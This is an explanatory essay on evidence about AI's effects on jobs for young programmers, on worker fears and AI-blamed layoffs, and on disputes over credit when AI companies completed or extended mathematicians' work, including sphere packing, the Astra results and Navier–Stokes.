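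The August 2026 revision, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records through June 2026. Its main sample covers the 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers employed each month by firms that used ADP throughout the period. The economists assigned workers to occupations by job title, then divided the occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up their tasks. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed. The rating applies to the occupation, so a developer counts as exposed even if her employer bans AI.

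The figures below illustrate the main result by applying the study's growth rates to each group, assuming each had 1,000 workers in November 2022.

| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | 1,000 | 890 |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If the number of young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with the number of other workers their age, there would be 1,100 of them. There are 890, a shortfall of 210, or 19%. The group has shrunk by 11%, from 1,000 to 890, and the rest of the shortfall is growth that didn't happen, so employers have not dismissed 19% of these workers.

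Employment of 40-year-olds in exposed occupations grew by about 10% (last row). If these occupations were simply going through a bad few years, it should have suffered too. The problem, whatever its cause, mostly affected people at the start of their careers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the cause was less hiring, with no increase in departures. Less hiring can shrink an age group because workers keep growing too old for it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young workers who all joined at 22, 250 turn 26 and leave the group each year. If employers hire 220 new people a year instead of 250, the group loses 30 a year and has about 890 left after three years and seven months. A 12% cut in hiring would be enough to produce the fall in the table without any layoffs. People who already have jobs would barely notice such a cut, which may help explain why established developers and new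 graduates describe such different job markets.

The gap is growing, but more slowly than a comparison of the 13% reported in 2025 with the 19% reported in 2026 would suggest, because the two figures were calculated differently. By the newer method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. For programmers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in July 2026, shows large declines in employment among those aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among the rest.

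The fall in young workers' employment may depend on how people use AI. Anthropic's published data on Claude use separates conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work through it or learn from the answer. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand over tasks, but it had no clear relationship with the other kind of use. The economists suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate offers, than judgement gained on the job. Coding agents are built to take on whole tasks, so if this explanation is right, they could hurt junior developers' job prospects more than autocomplete did.

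### Where the result is weaker

The economists describe their findings as early indicators and say they can't show that AI caused the decline. Their own checks give several reasons for caution.

Adjusting for education changes the result most. In the firms they could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank to about 9 points. The data can't show which of two explanations is right. Something else may have gone wrong for young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

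The ADP sample may also overstate the gap between the most and least exposed young workers nationally. From 2022 to 2024, that gap was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and a 2-point gap is small enough to be chance. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many programmers work, the gap is nearly the same (23 points in ADP and 21 in the Census survey). This casts more doubt on claims about young workers in general than on claims about young programmers.

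The calculation behind the original 13% has held up less well. It compared changes within the same firms, so that a firm's general troubles would not look like an effect of AI. The economists have since improved how they match job titles to occupations. With the newer data and the 2025 selection rules, the fall for the most exposed group is about 5% and could easily be chance, though the fall for the next most exposed group is still about 12%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

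### Interest rates, over-hiring and a tax rule

Iscenko and Millet (2026) challenged the Stanford study on the grounds of timing and interest rates. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when AI could do very little of their work. The US central bank had started raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for new projects, and a firm short of money can stop recruiting more easily than it can dismiss people.

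The Stanford economists answered in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that interest rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. In the later revision, they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the estimated gap barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. They note that the sensitivity figures date from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss what higher rates did to software companies. Their better argument is that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

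The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now attributes the decline in exposed occupations before 2024 mainly to causes other than AI. With the fullest set of controls, the decline only becomes statistically significant in 2024. By then the models were much better and far more people were using them, so an effect of AI from that year on is easier to believe.

Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have been correcting that. The economists tested this by removing computer occupations from their data, which left the gap almost unchanged at 19 points. Removing technology firms instead reduced it to about 17. They use the same test to address a change in tax rules. From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on programmers could owe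 tax on a profit it did not have.

These replies are good evidence that neither the technology slump nor the tax rule explains the fall among young accountants or receptionists. They don't help much with programmers, because the test excludes them. The end of the hiring boom, the tax rule and AI may all have hurt young developers together. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for software developed in the United States, so if the tax rule were the main cause, hiring of young developers should be recovering. A year later the dashboard shows no sign of that, but companies may be slow to respond.

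### Are there fewer programmers overall?

In *AI and Coder Employment*, US Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to count people of all ages in occupations that depend heavily on programming. The number of these workers grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. Growth stopped in the industries that employ the most coders.

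Some of that slowdown could reflect trouble in the software industry as a whole. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry's workforce. If an industry's workforce grows by 5% but its coders by only 2%, for example, the 3-point gap must come from something that affected coders more than their colleagues. After this adjustment, coder employment was still growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

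AI is an obvious possible cause, but the method can't show that it is responsible. Crane and Soto assume that a tax change would normally affect an industry's whole workforce proportionally. The 2022 tax rule raised the cost of developers but not of sales staff, so it could produce some of the same pattern.

Other figures look better for programmers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that advertised jobs for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the year to July 2026. Since 2022, unemployment has risen less among the workers most exposed to AI (0.77 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.85). A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to their employers' records found that AI had changed what people did at work, but not yet their employment, hours or pay.

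Cheaper programming can create programming jobs. TPRI (2026), a report from Boston University, argues that it has done so in software so far. Suppose a company needs ten developers to build 100 features a year, and an agent halves the work each feature takes. Five developers can then build the same 100. But if the company orders 250 features because each is half the price, it needs twelve or thirteen developers. If it orders only 150, it needs seven or eight, and two or three people lose their jobs. Economists call demand elastic when it grows enough to raise employment.

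In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) are confident that agents will not replace programmers. Crane and Soto are more cautious, and think demand is more likely to make up for the lost work in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to think of new things to build. Even then, the new jobs may not go to beginners. A company that orders 250 features might well want thirteen experienced people to supervise agents, which would not help a new graduate.

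Most of these studies are compatible with the Stanford one. People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the workers in the ADP sample, so their number can fall by a tenth while barely changing the total. Studies of unemployment or layoffs also tend to miss young people whom companies never hired. There is fairly good evidence that it has become harder to start working as a programmer, though not necessarily because of AI. So far there is little evidence that AI is pushing established programmers out of work.

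### A one-in-five chance of losing your job

Workers expect much worse. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't.

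A fairly small number of very worried people pull the average up. More than half of the workers who didn't use AI put their risk of job loss below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. But 10% of users thought they were more likely than not to lose their job, and some were certain of it.

Hartley and colleagues compared these beliefs with events by checking whether job advertisements fell, or job losses rose, in the occupations most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The estimates are slightly in the direction workers fear, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Where expected use of AI was 10 percentage points higher, there were 2.7% fewer job advertisements, but the true figure could be anything from a small rise to a fall of about 8%. The monthly share of workers who became unemployed was 0.14 percentage points higher, which is also within the range of chance.

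That is far from what workers expect. If 20% of people lost their jobs to AI over two years, about 0.9% would lose them each month. About 1.1% of workers become unemployed each month for any reason, so AI alone would nearly double the rate.

The researchers say that the fears "are not borne out", which is fair up to the end of 2025 but doesn't settle what happens after that. A worker who answered in March 2026 was predicting what would happen up to March 2028. The data on job advertisements stop in February 2025 and those on job losses in November 2025, before the most capable agents existed. One alternative measure of exposure, based on how people use Claude, shows a large and statistically significant fall in advertisements. Hartley and colleagues give it little weight because companies that are already struggling may push their staff to use AI to save money. Advertisements would then fall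 where AI use rises, whether or not AI was the cause.

They also found that people who use AI more are more afraid of it. Within the same broad occupation, each extra ten hours of use a week goes with a 3.2-point higher estimate of the risk. Among AI users with above-average fear, 16.9% used it for programming and 33.9% for writing, compared with 12.8% and 48.5% of the less fearful. The researchers' explanation is that somebody who drafts an e-mail with AI sees it as help, while somebody who watches it write working code sees it doing the main part of their job.

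Some of the most fearful workers may use AI heavily because their employer is under pressure, and they may have noticed that pressure.

### Block's layoffs

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, co-founder and chief executive of Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He told staff that the business was strong and attributed the decision to AI tools that allowed much smaller teams to do the work. Hartley and colleagues list Block, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP and IBM as large companies that have cited AI as a reason for big layoffs since 2025.

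Block may well have had more people than it needed, which would be another reason for the cut. Its staff more than tripled in four years, from fewer than 4,000 at the end of 2019 to about 13,000. Some of them came with companies it had bought, so the growth was not all careless hiring. Even after the cut, Block had about 50% more employees than before the pandemic.

Dorsey also had reasons to prefer the explanation he gave. It made the cut look like foresight by presenting Block as an early adopter of a new way of working, and it spared him from admitting the mistake of hiring too many people. Block's share price jumped after the announcement. The company makes an open-source coding agent, Goose, and benefits if people believe that agents can do this much.

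He may still have been right about AI. Agents had improved a great deal over the previous year, and Block's programmers were well placed to use them. But his announcement would have read much the same whether agents were already doing the work of 4,000 people, he expected them to do it soon, or he simply wanted a smaller company. To tell these apart, an outsider would need to know which jobs were cut, how much work agents were doing in those teams beforehand, and whether Block later hired people or contractors to do the same work. Even then, the outsider would learn little about other employers, since the payroll records suggest that most of the adjustment so far has come from hiring fewer people.

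### When companies blame AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that technology companies were "AI-washing" their layoffs, or using AI as an excuse for them. A month later the investor Marc Andreessen called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were heavily overstaffed. Both have an interest in AI not being blamed for unemployment. SIEPR, which refers to both remarks, says that labour economists are also sceptical of the AI explanation. It says that automation may have caused some narrow layoffs, while others correct for pandemic hiring or free up cash to invest in AI.

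An economist measuring automation would be right not to count programmers a company dismisses to pay for data centres, because no agent has taken over their work. But the programmers would also be right to say they lost their jobs because of AI, and better evidence about what agents can do wouldn't change their minds.

Surveys of employers suggest that AI accounts for a small part of recent job cuts. De Lima, Johnston and Malin of S&P Global report that the share of companies that had cut staff because of AI in the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added staff. Among large companies, the gap was 8 points for the past year and 13 points for changes expected in the year ahead. Only 24% of organisations named cutting staff as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 59% that named employee productivity.

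Of the 1,200 major companies in one S&P index, 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier and 13% had more, a difference of 70 points, compared with 8 in the survey. The survey covered a different set of companies, and differences in points don't show how many jobs each company cut. Even so, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI explains most of the shrinking.

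The survey depends on managers' own accounts, which can overstate or understate AI's effect. A manager may blame AI because it sounds modern, or may not count a job she left unfilled because an agent had made it unnecessary. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. One American respondent in S&P's interviews said that many companies now use AI "where they would have recruited a young person", and expected a skills shortage in a few years. That fits the payroll records better than the announcements of mass layoffs do.

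AI companies have done a lot to spread the fear of job loss. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He may be sincere, and a company that expected this and kept quiet would deserve more criticism. But Anthropic also sells Claude to the employers who would make the cuts. Junior programmers who believe the warning have little reason to feel that the company is on their side, and others may take it for advertising.

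### Having to use an agent

Developers find it harder to avoid a tool they distrust once their employer requires it. Hartley and colleagues note that firms increasingly consider employees' AI adoption in annual performance reviews. They cite the accounting firm KPMG, which Bloomberg reported in 2025 was going to rate staff on their use of AI. They add that the practice has led to concerns that companies are asking workers to train their replacements.

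A developer's manager might get a monthly count of how often each team member uses the coding agent. The developer doesn't know whether a low count will hurt her in the next round of layoffs, and a high one could suggest that the agent does most of her job. The sessions also record how she breaks down a problem, which mistakes she catches and how she corrects them, which could help anyone who wants to automate more of the work. Her employer, who decides whether she keeps her job, may have no plan to use the records this way, but she can't check.

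Monitoring also gives her a reason to use the agent badly. If her manager counts sessions, she can raise her score by asking the agent for changes she could make faster by hand, or by starting a task with it and then doing the work herself. Neither helps the company, and both inflate the figures, so management concludes that staff have come to like the tool. Any survey that treats daily use as a sign of trust has the same problem, since some daily users may have had no choice.

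Employers aren't especially confident in the technology either. De Lima and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of organisations in which 16% completely trusted the output of AI models from outside suppliers and another 30% mostly trusted it, down from 24% and 42% in 2023. Over the same period, organisations adopted AI for many more tasks. A developer who has to use an agent may therefore be checking its work for a company that doesn't trust the agent either, and she will probably take the blame if she misses a mistake.

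An employer can reasonably require programmers to use a coding agent. Companies have long chosen their programmers' tools, and some people find out that an agent is useful only because someone made them try it. An employer could avoid much of the distrust by judging the finished work, keeping session records out of performance reviews and saying in advance what will happen to any time the agent saves. Programmers who expect that saving to lead to job cuts on their own team have good reason to hope the agent fails.

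### Mathematicians and "the end of mathematics"

Academics have begun to worry about their own posts, and mathematicians have more reason than most. In early August 2026 about 40 of them met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what would be left for people to do once AI was far better than they were at research. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* describes the meeting. (The newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

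Daniel Litt, a professor at the University of Toronto, gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, AI produces so much advanced research that universities have little reason to keep human experts, and human expertise in mathematics disappears. Litt thinks this is unlikely, but he told the newspaper that mathematicians urgently need to adapt. Drew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that mathematicians might be "the canaries in the coal mine" for other professions, the same image the Stanford economists used.

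The threat is different in universities than in companies. Universities are unlikely to replace professors with agents, because professors also teach and many have permanent posts. Younger mathematicians are more exposed, because they still need results to get a job and usually learn to do research by working on open problems within their reach. AI is well suited to these problems, since there are many that nobody has seriously attempted for years. If AI solves them first, doctoral students lose training as well as publications, much as junior programmers lose training when agents fix the small bugs.

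Some mathematicians think their real work is safer than this suggests. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post that mathematics is about understanding results as well as proving them, and that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a readable version of an AI-generated result, found that the best models explain the easy steps at length and the hard ones only briefly. If that remains true, universities will need people to make sense of AI-generated results. But explaining proofs may require fewer people than finding them, and better models could overcome the weakness Wood describes.

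OpenAI's part in the meeting was awkward. One of the organisers, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced only weeks earlier, on receiving the field's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, that he was about to join the company to work on AI safety. Another, Sébastien Bubeck, already worked there. Bubeck said that mathematicians must come first, and described futures in which hundreds of them work together on one problem with AI's help, or act like museum curators and choose among AI's discoveries. But a museum needs far fewer curators than there are artists, and universities and funding bodies, not OpenAI, will decide how many mathematicians to pay.

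## Mathematicians overtaken by AI companies on public work

Young mathematicians can lose work to an AI company well before any university cuts jobs. In two cases from 2026, companies finished or built on mathematicians' work using what they had already made public. The companies didn't need to see private sessions or drafts, so the disputes are about credit, warning and ordinary decency.

### The sphere-packing proof in Lean

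The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely identical balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska, now at the Swiss university EPFL, solved it in eight dimensions, where the best arrangement fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. She won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, for the proof.

She built on a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. For balls of diameter 1, the method needs a function that is never positive at distances of 1 or more from the centre, and whose Fourier transform (a description of the function as a mixture of waves) is never negative. The function's value at the centre, divided by the transform's value there and multiplied by the volume of one ball, is an upper limit on the density of any packing. Viazovska found a function whose limit equals the density of the best known packing, which proves that no packing is denser.

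Nobody doubted Viazovska's proof, but in early 2024 she and Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate who wanted to learn the mathematics from her, began translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean can't check whether a term such as "density" is defined the way mathematicians mean it, so people have to get the definitions right. Hariharan, Viazovska and four others also wrote a blueprint, a detailed plan that breaks the proof into steps small enough to translate.

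In the Lean community's history *The Sphere Packing Project*, the project's maintainers say they kept the code private until June 2025 so that publication wouldn't affect Hariharan's master's project. They then opened it to everyone. The project's page, *Formalising Sphere Packing in Lean*, invites contributions and links to the code, the blueprint and a chart of which steps depend on which.

Math, Inc., a start-up whose AI system Gauss translates proofs into Lean, got in touch that autumn. Gauss had filled 30 gaps in the code, including a version of an integral that the team had struggled with for months. The company contributed some of these results and then stopped communicating for more than two months. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension eight first, but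 Han told him that Gauss had already finished it.

### What Gauss added, and who got the credit

Gauss had needed five days. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Math, Inc., report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that the code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 and that a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. The missing pieces Gauss supplied included a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one of the two parts of Viazovska's function unchanged and flips the sign of the other.

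Line counts exaggerate Gauss's share, because Gauss repeated itself and sometimes proved facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Hariharan and colleagues write that it also "directly used the human-written Lean code and blueprint". The 24-dimensional proof took another two weeks, and the company says it gave Gauss only the published paper for that one. So the human blueprint mattered for the earlier proof, but a company may not need one next time.

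Math, Inc. was fairly generous with credit. In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the company wrote that it had "helped" to verify the result, named all six members of the team and described what they had built. It also reported their estimate that the eight-dimensional case would have taken six more months. The two sides announced the result together after the team had checked the code, including whether Gauss had changed any definitions. If anything, EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* favors the team. It calls Gauss's role decisive but describes it as helping with "certain intermediate steps".

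Hariharan's complaint in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* was different. He said that the team had worked hard on the proof for two years, only for Math, Inc. to solve it. The team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the remaining work. Hariharan had already finished his master's project and is the first author of the joint paper, so he may have lost less than that student. But he lost the chance to finish what he had started, along with months of problems to learn from, and much of the work left is tidying up machine-written code.

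Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. told Scientific American that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, and that it was surprised when a test run produced the whole proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he said, and promised more care in future. His account is believable and explains most of the silence, but it doesn't explain why nobody wrote to the team before testing Gauss on the proof they were working on. An e-mail might have given them time to find the student another topic.

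Talia Ringer, a computer scientist who works on machine-checked proofs, has pointed out that companies may claim to have subsumed work when they haven't. Gauss completed the theorem but not the rest of the project. The team also wanted readable code that other mathematicians could reuse and a better understanding of Viazovska's argument. For instance, Gauss proved that certain integrals keep their value when the path of integration changes between the particular shapes in this proof, but the team would like a version for a broader class of shapes because the next project will need different ones. Hariharan and colleagues are still working out how closely Gauss followed the intended proof.

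Math, Inc. doesn't deny any of this. It wrote that a proof that compiles "is not the end of the story", and is helping with the clean-up. But a funder or hiring committee that hears only that an AI finished the job in five days may conclude that nothing worthwhile is left, or that the first two years didn't matter much.

### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each solving or making substantial progress on an open problem. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, found the arguments. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. The Lean translations show that the proofs are correct, but not whether the ideas are new or whose they were.

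OpenAI first announced that these problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the results used recent ideas without proper credit. The headline attributes the charge of misconduct to "experts", but only one of the two critics quoted in the article, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, spoke of misconduct. Miller had worked with Viazovska on the 24-dimensional packing proof.

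His accusation concerns sphere packing in very high dimensions, where nobody knows the densest arrangement and mathematicians try to lower the proven upper limit on density. The best limit since 1978 had been roughly proportional to 0.6602^d, where d is the number of dimensions. Astra's is roughly proportional to 0.6577^d. In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring smaller terms in both formulas.

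Astra's argument again uses Cohn and Elkies's functions. An early step applies the Mellin transform, which rewrites a function of distance so that taking its Fourier transform becomes a reflection followed by multiplication by a known factor. This makes a function and its Fourier transform much easier to study together. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Miller objected that OpenAI had presented this step as an innovation, although he and Cohn had used it on the same functions in a 2016 paper. He said a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned their paper first.

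Miller was criticising OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a guide to the ten proofs that a model wrote. For the Mellin step, the guide cites a 1971 textbook and a standard reference work, but not Cohn and Miller. The textbook is a fair source for the general fact, but Miller says he and Cohn were the first to apply that fact to Cohn and Elkies's functions. His complaint looks justified on that point, because the textbook isn't a source for that application.

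OpenAI's main paper may have done slightly better. *ThanksNOTgiving*, a post on flyingpenguin, a blog that is very critical of OpenAI, reports that the paper cites Cohn and Miller once, for a different, preliminary step. If that citation was there from the start, OpenAI knew about their paper, which makes its failure to credit them for the Mellin step harder to excuse. But OpenAI may have added the citation after the complaint.

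Whether this is misconduct depends partly on intent. The US government's rules for the research it funds count plagiarism as misconduct but exclude honest error. They don't bind OpenAI here, but they are a reasonable standard. Miller told Scientific American that the company was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way". He was less sure in his own statement, where he suggested that OpenAI might have been careless, or that its model might have absorbed the literature too thoroughly to trace its sources. He said he would like to believe the second explanation. He had also stopped looking after the second page, so his view that the problem is systematic was mostly a guess. On 16 August he said OpenAI still hadn't replied to him.

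### The non-sofic group and a quantum game

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shufflings of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table to any desired accuracy. Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and for more than 25 years nobody could find a group that wasn't sofic, until Astra constructed one.

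Astra's proof relies heavily on two earlier results. In 2016 Gábor Kun proved that, for groups with a certain rigidity property, the finite imitations break up into tightly connected pieces called expanders. In 2019 he and Andreas Thom proved that a good imitation on a single expander severely limits which other groups can act alongside the first. Astra matched up Kun's separate pieces and extracted one to which the 2019 theorem applies. It then chose a companion group that breaks the limit, so the combined group can't be sofic.

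Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that these papers showed the field had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper and blamed the company's "big PR machine". The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Kun works, confirms that the manuscript names both results as the main inputs to this part of the proof. (Thom, summarising the result on the forum MathOverflow, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".)

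This complaint is about publicity, not plagiarism. Most readers would take "no progress on the main result" to mean that people had given up or got nowhere, when two of them had supplied the main tools. OpenAI could say that the phrase was literally true, since neither paper had produced a non-sofic group.

A third result drew a milder response. It concerns games played by two people who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. If they can win a game at most 90% of the time, their chance of winning 50 separate, independent rounds is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. When they receive all 50 sets of questions at once, they can coordinate their answers across rounds and may do better. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning every round still falls as the number of rounds grows, but he could guarantee only a slow decline. Astra proved that it falls exponentially.

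OpenAI cites Yuen's paper, and a researcher sent him the write-up a couple of days before the release. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen was gratified that the proof started where his had stopped, and he accused nobody of misconduct. But he disliked the write-up, which spends pages on routine preparation and introduces the crucial idea in its fourth section as if it were obvious. He said that when people write like that, he wonders what they are trying to hide. An ordinary reader would also find it hard to tell which part was Yuen's and which was new.

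None of these critics made a specific charge about the other seven results, although Miller expected similar problems elsewhere.

OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It promised small updates to the paper and replaced the sentence about a decade without progress. According to flyingpenguin, it did not note the change. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics and argued that claiming human authorship for an AI's proof would be dishonest. That argument covers how to divide credit between Astra and OpenAI's staff, but not Miller's question about credit for people outside the company.

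### An ordinary risk of open research?

Researchers who publish unfinished work accept that somebody else may finish it. Hariharan's team knew this, which is presumably why they kept the code private until his master's project was safe. Making it public attracted contributors they had never met, but it also invited everyone to read the code, so they can hardly object that Math, Inc. did. Priority protects a finished result but doesn't give anyone the exclusive right to work on a problem.

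Specialists can sometimes continue their work after being overtaken. MathWorld lists a paper by Fournier-Facio on a new kind of non-sofic group, dated 14 August, and another by Kun and Thom, dated 20 August. All three were building on Astra's result within three weeks. A student whose thesis was the problem itself would find that harder.

The biggest change is that researchers have less time to react. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, gives an example from her own unfinished work in *Mathematicians need to act* (2026). If she told a colleague her idea for a proof, he would need three to six months to write it up, and other mathematicians would think badly of him for scooping somebody so junior. She guesses that a leading model could write it up for about $200. During the months a human rival needs, she could publish first, hear about the competition at a conference or propose a joint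 paper. She would not have time to do any of these if a model finished over a weekend.

A company can also try far more problems than any rival mathematics department. OpenAI said the tokens for the ten Astra solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each, though Willison read the figure as up to $2,000 each. It excludes staff, model development and failed attempts, and Willison notes that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

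Suppose a company spends $200 on each of 1,000 open problems and solves 1% of them. It can then announce ten results for $200,000. A student who has worked on one of those problems for three years has only a 1% risk of being scooped, but she faces that risk again with every new model, and it grows as the models improve. She may lose her thesis if the company solves her problem, while a failed attempt costs the company $200.

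The amounts of money in these two cases were too small to explain what happened on their own. Yuen could have found $200, but he couldn't use the better model that OpenAI's staff had. A month before the release, he had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem and made little headway. OpenAI's staff had that advantage for about a month, until the company launched Astra publicly on 3 September. OpenAI has also offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Wider access makes the contest between professors and companies fairer, but Chu's idea is no safer, because everyone who hears it can then ask a model to finish it.

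Money matters on the hardest problems. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine newsletter, that OpenAI directed 10,000 agents at the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Few university departments could pay for an effort of that size, even with access to the same model.

Chu expects mathematicians to become more secretive and wants them to stop collaborating with AI companies. Secrecy would protect some unfinished ideas but would seriously hinder collaboration. If Hariharan's team had hidden their blueprint, Gauss might have taken longer, but the team would have lost the strangers who helped them. A boycott wouldn't have stopped the 24-dimensional translation, because Gauss needed only a published paper.

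Advance notice would do more good. Math, Inc. could have written to six people whose names were on a public website, and OpenAI could have sent each proof to the mathematicians whose work it built on a few weeks before release. Two days' warning wasn't enough for Yuen, who was busy. According to *OpenAI met une nouvelle fois en colère la communauté des mathématiciens*, an article on a French site for developers, the mathematicians who met at OpenAI in August asked it not to release results only through a blog or a tweet, and the company seems to have ignored them. Waiting a few weeks does mathematics very little harm when a problem has been open since 1999, though it may harm an AI company more if the company thinks a competitor is about to announce the same result.

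## The Navier–Stokes dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

The sphere-packing team had published its blueprint for anyone to use. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor who studies the equations of fluids, had instead put unpublished drafts into OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, while working with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Late on 7 September 2026, the pair published results on three fluid equations. About twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that its own agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a much more famous question that the pair's work was leading to. OpenAI admits it started on the problem after hearing a rumour about Buckmaster and Alpöge, but denies having seen their work.

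### How a fluid's speed can become infinite

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid. For a fluid of density 1 that nobody can compress, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and moment, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right-hand side gives the three possible causes of that acceleration: differences in the pressure p, friction with the neighbouring fluid (ν is the viscosity, high for honey and low for water), and an external force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A flow is unforced if f is zero. Without viscosity, the equations become the simpler Euler equations.

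The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks, must stay smooth. If not, the speed somewhere in the fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that a real fluid can't do this because it consists of molecules, so a blowup has no immediate practical consequences.

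A single number can show how a blowup happens. Suppose a speed u starts at 1 and grows at a rate of u². Then u = 1/(1−t), which is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinite at time 1, with no outside force. If an outside force had to supply all that growth, the force would become infinite too. Such a blowup would prove little, because anyone can write down a velocity that blows up and call whatever is left over in the equation a force; the hard part is making that force smooth.

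OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the terms describing the motion become enormous but cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, unforced flows always stay smooth, either in infinite space or in a space that repeats in every direction. Under C and D, a smooth force can make a smooth flow blow up in the same two settings. OpenAI proved C and D. Its proof doesn't show that an unforced flow can blow up, so A could also be true.

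### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's cascade

Both teams built on a method developed by Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University. After a breakthrough in 2013, most researchers looked for a blowup by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then accounting for every possible error. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 thesis introduced techniques that needed no computer.

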